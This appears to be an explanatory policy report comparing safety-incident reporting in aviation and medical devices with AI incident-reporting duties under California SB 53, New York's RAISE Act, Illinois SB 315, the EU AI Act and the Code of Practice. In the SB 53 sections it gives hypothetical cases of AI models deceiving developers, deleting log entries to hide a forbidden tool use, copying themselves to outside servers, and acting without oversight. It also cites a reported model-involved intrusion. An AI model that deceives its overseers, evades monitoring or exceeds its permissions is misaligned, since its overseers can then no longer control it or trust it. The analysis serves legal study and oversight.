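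The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular, describes how NASA processes safety reports. Each form has a strip that identifies the reporter. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy, then deletes details that could identify anyone named in the report. But it passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.

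A pilot gets two separate protections. The first is the ban on using reports for enforcement, which also covers information derived from a report but does not apply to accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of the same violation from another source, such as a controller, it may still take action. It will then waive the fine or the suspension of the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
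- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years
- the person proves that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

The waiver removes the penalty, but the FAA can still record a violation. Suppose a pilot crosses a runway without clearance by mistake, and both the pilot and a controller report it. If the FAA records a violation, it counts against the pilot for the next five years, and a second mistake within that time could bring a suspension even if the pilot reports it promptly.

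The two protections also differ in legal force. The ban on using the reports is in a binding regulation, section 91.25 of the FAA's rules. The waiver is FAA policy, and the circular that sets it out states that its contents "do not have the force and effect of law". Pilots evidently trust the policy anyway, since AOPA observes that they often file reports to qualify for the waiver.

This incentive brings in information the FAA would otherwise miss, but it also skews the record towards mistakes that could lead to a penalty. A mechanic who notices a confusing manual has less to gain from filing a report than a pilot who has just flown at the wrong altitude.

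### How much goes unreported

*CALLBACK*, the newsletter of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), says the system receives more than 10,000 reports a month. The FDA receives more than 2 million medical-device reports a year, most of them about malfunctions, according to MedTech Dive. A threshold of death or serious injury would have excluded most of those reports.

Unreported events are much harder to count, because researchers need another way to detect them. In *Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting* (1986), the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, found that less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that the more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Manufacturers had to report at the time, but hospitals did not. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, but only for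 deaths and serious injuries. The estimate is therefore too old to describe current practice, though hospitals still have no duty to report a malfunction that harmed nobody.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a later study by the inspector general of the US health department, helps to explain why staff do not report. Doctors reviewed the records of a sample of Medicare patients and identified events in which care had harmed the patient. Investigators then asked the hospitals which of these events their own reporting systems had recorded, and the answer was an estimated 14 percent. Staff had not thought the event was reportable in 62 percent of cases, and in 25 percent they had not reported an event that they usually would.

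The study concerned harm to patients and reports within hospitals, so its figures do not apply to near misses or to reports to a regulator. It does suggest that many people stay silent because they do not recognise an event as reportable. Protection from punishment would not solve that problem, and a list of named events might help more.

It is also hard to show that voluntary reporting makes people safer. *Trends in Healthcare Incident Reporting and Relationship to Safety and Quality Data in Acute Hospitals* (Hutchinson et al., 2009) found that English hospitals that reported more incidents tended to score better on measures of safety culture, but it found no apparent link between reporting rates and death rates. Because the study compared hospitals with one another, it cannot show whether reporting improved the culture or a better culture led to more reporting. Overall death rates are also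 a rough measure of safety, because most hospital deaths are unrelated to reportable incidents.

The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) collects voluntary reports from employees of its member companies. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) counted 1,072 reports from 292 members in the first half of 2025. The monthly number fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, and regulatory violations fell from six to zero. The foundation suggested that winter weather and holiday traffic had raised the January figure and that training and compliance had improved, but it acknowledged that fewer people may have been taking part. A count of voluntary reports cannot separate these explanations. For the same reason, nobody can use the number of reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to work out how often near misses occur.

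The large aviation reporting systems are better at revealing a hazard than at measuring how common it is. A single detailed report about two similar-sounding waypoints can get one of them renamed. But the reports should not get credit for the industry's low accident rate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

### Too many reports to read

Spending five minutes on each of 2 million device reports a year would take FDA staff about 167,000 hours, or roughly 93 people working full time, and five minutes is not long enough to investigate a report. The FDA cautions in *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* that the reports have limitations and are only one of several sources it uses to monitor devices.

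A lower reporting threshold catches more warnings but makes each one harder to find. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board later counted more than 15,000 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport. An FAA risk-assessment tool flagged 874 incidents there for review in the three years before the crash. According to testimony at the board's hearing, reviewers identified none of them as a risk of a near mid-air collision.

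The records existed, so a lower reporting threshold would not have helped. Someone had to notice that the same kind of encounter kept happening in the same place, and a reviewer who assesses incidents one at a time can easily miss that. DORA at least requires firms to check for recurring incidents every month, though only within their own records. It has applied only since January 2025, so it is too early to judge how well the check works.

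NASA staff *triage* incoming reports, quickly screening them for crimes, accidents and urgent hazards to decide which need attention soonest. When a report describes an urgent hazard, they remove the names and promptly alert the FAA and others who need to know. NASA explains that its analysts are pilots, mechanics and retired controllers, so they are better placed than a clerk to spot an unusual danger in a routine account. This approach takes a good deal of expert time and would be difficult to extend to 2 million reports a year.

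The FDA reduces the number of reports by accepting periodic summaries. In 2007 Congress changed the law so that manufacturers of many lower-risk devices would report malfunctions every quarter, but the agency kept requiring individual reports while it worked out the details. Since 2018, the FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* has let manufacturers of eligible devices file quarterly summaries instead. Each summary covers one combination of brand, model and type of problem, and gives the number of malfunctions. A company with 600 malfunctions in a quarter, spread over two models of one brand and five types of problem, would send at most 10 summaries. Manufacturers must still report every death and serious injury individually.

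Summaries make a rise in one type of failure easier to see, but a malfunction in the first week of a quarter may take more than three months to reach the FDA, compared with 30 days for an individual report. The manufacturer also chooses the problem code, and a poor choice can split one pattern across several summaries.

An earlier FDA summary programme had a more serious flaw. Kaiser Health News reported in March 2019 that manufacturers had sent at least 1.1 million incident reports since 2016 to a database the public could not see. For surgical staplers in 2016, the public database showed 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who checked the public database would have concluded that staplers rarely failed. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old data.

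The FDA publishes the current summaries in its public database. It requires an individual report the first time a manufacturer encounters a new type of malfunction and allows summaries only for later cases, so its staff get a full description of each unfamiliar fault and then a simple count of its recurrences.

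## What AI laws require developers to report

Companies that train the most advanced AI models mostly do not have to report faults that have hurt no one, whereas makers of medical devices have to report many such faults. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring these AI companies to report certain incidents. All three laws use the same definition, under which most events count only after someone has been harmed. Incidents must also cause actual harm to be reportable under the EU's AI Act, but the Act covers more kinds of harm.

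The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026, and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Who owes a report in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025. The law took effect in January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

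The reporting duty falls on *frontier developers*, meaning people or companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Because the duty starts with training, a developer may have to file a report about a model it has never released.

A company that only builds a product on someone else's model doesn't have to report anything, because it hasn't used enough computing itself to be covered. If the product harms a customer and the company doesn't tell the model's developer, the developer may never find out. US medical device law has the same weakness when hospitals don't report malfunctions.

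Under SB 53, a developer whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, counting its affiliates, is a *large frontier developer*. Large developers have extra duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller developers must report the same incidents as large ones, but only large developers face the law's penalties.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 calls a reportable event a *critical safety incident*. There are four kinds:

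| Event | Key words | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model, or tampering with it | "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that "results in death or bodily injury" | At least one person injured or killed |
| Catastrophic harm | "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Harm from a catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control | "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | At least one person injured or killed |
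| Deception of the developer | "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | None, but the behaviour must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

SB 53 does not require developers to report a theft of model weights until it leads to an injury or a death. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, objected that stolen weights should be a "huge, huge red flag" for the authorities because the theft leads to the injuries. Her objection is strong because a report filed after the first injury cannot help prevent it.

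The legislature narrowed the definition late in the process. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), amendments meant to address opponents' concerns limited certain kinds of incident to those that result in harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers contains a second, wider definition of "critical safety incident", possibly a remnant of earlier drafting. Under this definition, a theft of model weights counts if it damages property, even if nobody is hurt. The definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not add to what the developer must report.

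**Catastrophic harm.** A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
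- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's share value does not count. The definition also excludes risks from information available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

It is unclear how much harm must occur before a developer has to report an incident. Suppose a model acting without oversight breaks into several payment companies and does $40 million of damage. Nobody is hurt, but the same attack could easily have done more than $1 billion of damage. On one reading, the developer has nothing to report, because the catastrophic risk has not materialised unless the damage exceeds $1 billion. On another, the risk materialised when the attack succeeded, and any resulting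 harm makes the incident reportable.

The narrower reading fits the definition better, because the figures of 50 people and $1 billion are part of what makes the risk catastrophic. But the law sets no minimum for "harm" itself, so a cautious developer would report the attack.

SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control if it injures even one person, however slightly. The law does not define loss of control. A model that copied itself to an outside server against its developer's instructions would probably qualify, but the developer would have to report it under this category only if somebody was injured.

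**Deception.** This is the only kind of incident that a developer may have to report before any harm occurs, and it has several conditions:

- The model must use deception. A model that openly ignores an instruction does not meet this condition.
- It must deceive its developer. Lying to a customer is not enough.
- The deception must serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.
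- It must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The exception for evaluations is reasonable in principle. Researchers deliberately provoke models into deceiving them, and reporting every success would make the few important reports hard to find. But the exception covers only evaluations designed to bring out the deception. It would not apply if a model falsified its monitoring records during a test of its chemistry knowledge. This limit matters for the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which began during an evaluation of cyber skills.

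The condition about increased risk is the hardest to apply. Suppose a coding agent uses a tool its developer has forbidden, then deletes the log entries that would reveal it. The agent has deceived its developer and subverted the developer's monitoring, but whether this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk depends on what else the developer thinks the model could hide. Companies might therefore disagree about whether the same incident is a minor product fault or a sign that the model could conceal a cyberattack.

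SB 53 does not explain "materially increased", whereas the FDA has explained what it means by a "likely" injury. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has a reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, that links to a filing portal and refers readers to the text of the bill for more information.

### Deadlines, reports and penalties in California

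A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour duty applies only to critical safety incidents, so it covers less than it seems to. If thieves copied a model's weights and announced that they would use the model to attack a city's water supply the next week, SB 53 would not require the developer to warn anyone. The danger would be imminent, but nobody would have been hurt yet and the model would not have deceived its developer. Most developers would presumably call the police anyway, but an emergency rule should not rely on them to do so voluntarily.

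The law requires much less detail than the US reactor rules do. A report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same portal. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models too, but does not require it.

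The California Public Records Act does not apply to the reports, so journalists and rival developers cannot obtain them by request. The office and the state's Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 1, 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual anonymised and aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

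Confidentiality may make developers more candid, but such a summary will be a poor way to warn other developers. Very few companies train models this large, so even a little technical detail could reveal which company was involved, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. An engineer at another company may learn that a model deceived its developer without learning which safeguard it defeated.

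Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. These summaries could alert the office to a problem before it becomes a reportable incident, but developers do not have to list near misses in them.

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue, and the largest developers have many times as much revenue. The fine alone is unlikely to determine whether a company reports, though the publicity of a lawsuit might.

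### New York and Illinois

As first passed, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was tougher than California's law. Under that version, according to San Francisco Public Press, developers had to report a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Tsalidis thought this closed the gap concerning stolen weights. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

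Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the act's old definition of a safety incident with California's four kinds of incident and reduces the penalties. New York's act therefore no longer requires developers to report a theft of weights that has injured nobody, and California's law doesn't either.

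Illinois followed with SB 315. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same four kinds of incident and the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The states differ mainly in what happens after an incident:

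| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Start of the deadline | Discovery of the incident | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
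| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First annual summary | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

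When the reporting period starts can matter as much as its length. Suppose a developer loses control of a model in 2027 and someone is injured. By noon on March 3, engineers have enough evidence for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. The company's lawyers deliberate for another week and formally agree at noon on March 10.

In Illinois, the developer has to report by noon on March 6. In California, the deadline depends on what "discovering" an incident means, which SB 53 leaves unclear. The deadline is March 18 if it means having good reason to believe one occurred, and March 25 if it means reaching a firm conclusion that one did.

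New York's wording could support either March 6 or March 13, because it allows 72 hours from a determination "or" from learning the facts. March 6 is the better reading, since a developer could otherwise extend the deadline by delaying its determination. Illinois's law avoids this problem by leaving out the reference to a determination.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of frontier models will operate in all three states. A developer with a single nationwide procedure will need to meet Illinois's deadline, so it would have a report ready long before California requires one. The three states could still disagree about whether the event was reportable.

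New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contact people, and to help pay for administering the law. Each authority will therefore have a list of the main companies that must report to it, which SB 53 does not provide for. Officials can use the statements to contact a company when a news story suggests that it has failed to report an incident, although the statements themselves do not disclose incidents.

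Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency. A framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the auditor may find that the company's process for classifying them is weak. The reporting duty is in a different section, and the law does not tell the auditor to look for incidents that the company should have reported.

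### How the state definitions could change

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who has to report. The law does not require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which has larger gaps. In New York and Illinois, annual reports must include any recommended updates to the law as a whole.

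New York can also act without a new statute. Its office may write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, including for information provided after a critical safety incident. It could probably require developers to explain what caused an incident and what they have changed since. It would have a weaker legal basis for making thefts without injuries reportable as critical safety incidents, because a regulation cannot change a definition in the statute.

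On August 22, 2026, a month after disclosing its models' part in the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI proposed a stricter California law with more explicit duties to monitor models during training and evaluation. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* (2026), developers would have to watch for behaviour that could bypass other organisations' security controls and compromise confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, particularly against models' attempts to bypass internal controls.

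A monitoring duty would help with reporting, because California's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that does not monitor its training runs may discover few incidents. But better monitoring would not by itself make more events reportable. A developer that saw a model break into another company's servers would still have to determine whether anybody was hurt, whether a catastrophic risk had materialised, or whether the model had deceived it in the way SB 53 describes.

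### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU AI Act calls its reportable event a *serious incident*. Under Article 3(49), which Sidhu and colleagues quote, this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
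- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU threshold is far below the 50 casualties or $1 billion that make a risk catastrophic in the American laws, and an incident need not involve theft or a loss of control. If an AI system that manages traffic lights shows green to two crossing roads and a driver dies, the incident falls within the EU definition. In California, the death would probably not be reportable even if the system ran on a frontier model, unless the error counted as a loss of control.

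If a model deceives its developer's monitoring without harming anyone, SB 53 may require the developer to report it. The EU definition does not cover the incident because it has no category for near misses.

The infrastructure category covers only disruption that is both serious and irreversible. A power cut that ends after two days might not qualify, but it would if someone died as a result, because death is a separate category.

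Two duties in the Act use this definition, one for AI models and one for AI systems. Here, a *model* is a trained network that can be built into many products, and a *system* is a product that people use.

**General-purpose models.** Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must track and document serious incidents, and report relevant information about them and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

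The Act sets no deadline in days for this report, and Article 55 leaves the provider to judge what delay is undue. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice suggests more precise limits. The duty to keep track of incidents also gives the provider some responsibility for looking for them, which SB 53's reporting section does not.

The definition fits this duty awkwardly because it refers to a malfunctioning AI system, while Article 55 binds the provider of a model. If a hospital uses a chatbot that another company built on the model, the model's provider may be two steps away from the patient. The words "directly or indirectly" suggest that the provider should still report if it learns that the model contributed to serious harm.

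The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. The risk of a fine is therefore a much stronger reason to report in the EU than in California.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, border control or road traffic management, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they happened. Providers must report an incident as soon as they establish that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

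The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate the incident, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. This protects evidence that a software update could destroy. Organisations that use a high-risk system must also tell the provider about serious incidents.

Some industries already have equivalent reporting rules. If a medical device contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer reports injuries under the EU's device laws and reports only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. Member states set the penalties for failing to report under Article 73.

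These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on July 27, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The *National Law Review* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws. Since Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, it will have little practical effect before those dates.

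The Act also required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. The Commission released a draft for public comment that September. Neither the draft nor a final version can change the definition, but authorities and courts are likely to consult the guidance on questions such as when a disruption is irreversible.

### Counting repeated AI incidents

None of these laws requires developers to add together small incidents that share a cause, as EU banks must. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many people or separate deployments.

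The American laws do not define a single incident, and how events are counted could decide whether they are reportable at all. Suppose a model acting without oversight steals $2 million from each of 1,000 companies. The $2 billion total exceeds the threshold if the thefts count as one incident, but each theft alone is far below it. Counting the thefts together makes sense when one model carries out one plan. It is harder to justify if 1,000 customers were each running their own copy and the same fault appeared in all of them.

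The definition can more easily include repeated deception, because it describes a model that "uses deceptive techniques" rather than a single act. A developer that finds 20 small attempts to evade its monitoring can reasonably ask whether the pattern shows a materially increased risk, even if no single attempt does. The developer is not required to search its records for such patterns.

A single death meets the EU definition, regardless of how many other people the fault affects. Adding incidents together would matter mainly for minor harms. If a faulty system causes many small losses, none of which is serious harm to property on its own, the Act does not specify whether the provider should combine them.

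| | California, New York and Illinois | EU, general-purpose models (Article 55) | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Necessary except for deception: an injury, a death, or harm from a catastrophic risk | Necessary: serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Same definition |
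| Near misses | Only deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | No duty | No duty |
| Internal use | Included; large developers also send regular summaries of their risk assessments | Doubtful for a model the provider has never put on the market | Included once the provider puts the system into service, even for its own use; most earlier research and testing is exempt |
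| Repeated events | No rule for combining them; a catastrophic risk must concern a single incident | No rule for combining them | No rule for combining them |

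## Whether voluntary AI codes and company frameworks bind

A developer that isn't required to report an incident under the state laws or the EU AI Act may still have voluntarily promised to report it. Most of the large AI companies have signed a European code of practice, published safety frameworks or joined an accord with the White House. California could also make federal guidance on incident reporting enforceable against developers that choose to follow it.

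| Text | Who can enforce it | Against whom | What the authority has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | European Commission, indirectly | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A breach of the AI Act; breaking the Code is only evidence |
| Federal guidance designated under SB 53 | California's Attorney General | Large frontier developers that chose to follow it | A failure to meet the guidance |
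| A company's own safety framework | California's Attorney General | The large frontier developer that wrote it | A failure to comply with the framework |
| White House accord | Nobody | The six companies that signed | Not applicable, though a broken promise might breach a law against deceptive practices |

### The EU Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Where the AI Act asks for reports of serious incidents only "without undue delay", Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

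- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations

After the first report, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the company sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If a company learns on March 1 that its model contributed to a death, its first report is due by March 11. If it files that day, an update is due by April 8. If it resolves the incident on May 1, the final report is due by June 30.

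The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause, which is far more than the short description California requires. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in news stories, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report them. These steps make a company more likely to hear about it if, for example, a hospital chatbot built on its model harms a patient.

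The five-day category matters most for near misses, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. If someone copies a model's weights but nobody has used them yet, a signatory could argue, probably correctly, that this is not a serious incident under the Act, since none of the harms in the Act has occurred and a voluntary code cannot widen a statutory definition. But the Code sets a separate deadline for reporting such breaches, so the signatory would have trouble arguing that it had not promised to report one.

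The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the incident commitment. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (an officially recognised technical standard). Only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. Signing the Code therefore gives a company less protection than meeting such a standard would, but it gives the company a method that the Commission has already assessed as adequate. The Commission has also said that it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and that other providers may receive more requests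 for information.

A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. Meta could set its own 20-day deadline for reporting a death, but it would have to explain why 20 days is not an undue delay when its competitors have accepted 10. The Code therefore affects even companies that refused to sign it. Britain's approved codes on workplace safety have a similar effect, although the AI Act has no rule that treats a breach as proved when a company departs from the Code.

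Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for breaching the Act or refusing to supply information, among other grounds. Breaking the Code is not one of those grounds, but the Commission must take Code commitments into account when it sets the amount. The article does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine, though the Commission's guidelines describe them as a possible mitigating factor.

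If a signatory took 25 days to report a death, the Commission could fine it for undue delay and use its promise to report deaths within 10 days as evidence. Taking 25 days to report a breach that harmed nobody would also break the Code, but before fining the company, the Commission would have to prove that the breach was a serious incident under the Act.

The Commission gained the power to impose these fines on August 2, 2026, so nobody yet knows how much weight it will give a broken commitment. Only the Commission can enforce the Code, and people harmed by a model cannot sue a company merely for missing one of the Code's deadlines.

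### When California can enforce federal guidance

SB 53 contains an unusual clause under which a developer can choose to follow federal guidance in place of the state's reporting rules. The text, as reproduced by CounselStack, an online legal library, sets out the steps:

1. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
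2. A developer that wants to follow the document declares this to the office.
3. California then deems the developer to comply with the state's reporting section to the extent that it meets the document's standards.
4. If the developer fails to meet them, it violates SB 53.
5. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation. The office must revoke it if the document no longer meets the conditions.

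Suppose a federal agency publishes guidance in which it asks developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and California designates that guidance under SB 53. Two developers, only one of which has declared that it will follow the guidance, each discover a critical safety incident on March 1 and report it on March 6. The developer that made the declaration has violated SB 53, but the other has not, because California's own deadline is March 16.

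The federal agency could not penalise either company just for departing from its advice. California could act against the first company because it chose the guidance and a state statute makes that choice binding. SB 53 allows penalties for certain violations, including failure to report an incident, but does not expressly cover every breach of a designated document. A large developer that reports on time but leaves out a detail the guidance requests might therefore violate the law without facing a penalty. A smaller developer would face no penalty for leaving out the detail or for failing to report.

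A developer might still prefer the guidance because a designated document does not have to require reports to the state. The developer could then send one report to a federal agency and none to California. California would depend on the federal agency to pass the information on, and the state's annual summary of incidents might leave some out.

Letting companies meet one reporting duty by following a different set of rules can leave some problems unreported. In US nuclear law, the NRC let operators meet their duty to report defects by following its event-reporting rules, even when those rules required no report. SB 53 reduces that risk by accepting only federal documents at least roughly as strict as its own reporting section, but "substantially equivalent" still allows differences. A federal agency can also revise guidance without public comment, so the Office of Emergency Services would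 have to keep checking that the document still qualified.

California does not appear to have designated any document so far, and it has few to choose from. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) observed, after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, that Congress had never passed comprehensive legislation on AI development. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, which is different from collecting incident reports. The White House accord of September 2026 contains no reporting standard that California could compare with its own.

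### Frameworks that companies must follow once they write them

Large AI companies published safety frameworks before any law required them to. The frameworks describe which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Until 2026, a company that broke its framework risked criticism and perhaps a claim that it had deceived the public, like the one the Federal Trade Commission brought against Google over an advertising code.

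According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must cover 10 topics, including how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The company must review it every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

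The law specifies the topics a company's framework must cover but mostly leaves the standards to the company. A company might promise an outside review of every model, or only explain how it decides when to commission one. A company that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, the same maximum as for failing to report an incident.

These rules could make near misses reportable in practice. If a company promises in its framework to tell the government whenever a model escapes a test environment, it has to keep that promise even if the escape is not a critical safety incident. But companies had promised very little of this kind before SB 53 took effect. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no framework published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI for reporting serious incidents.

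The commitments closest to incident reporting concerned a model's abilities rather than incidents. Anthropic wrote that it "will notify" a relevant US government entity if a model needs stronger protections than its ASL-2 standard, its baseline level of safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that "we aim to share" information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A court could determine whether Anthropic had sent a notice much more easily than whether Google DeepMind had aimed to share information.

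### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent allegation that a developer had broken its own framework under SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation against OpenAI in February, days after the company released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

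OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities. It was the first model to receive that rating. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had promised that a model with this rating would have added safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

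OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the model's safety report to clarify the intended meaning.

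Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also questioned OpenAI's evidence. The company had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. An earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own.

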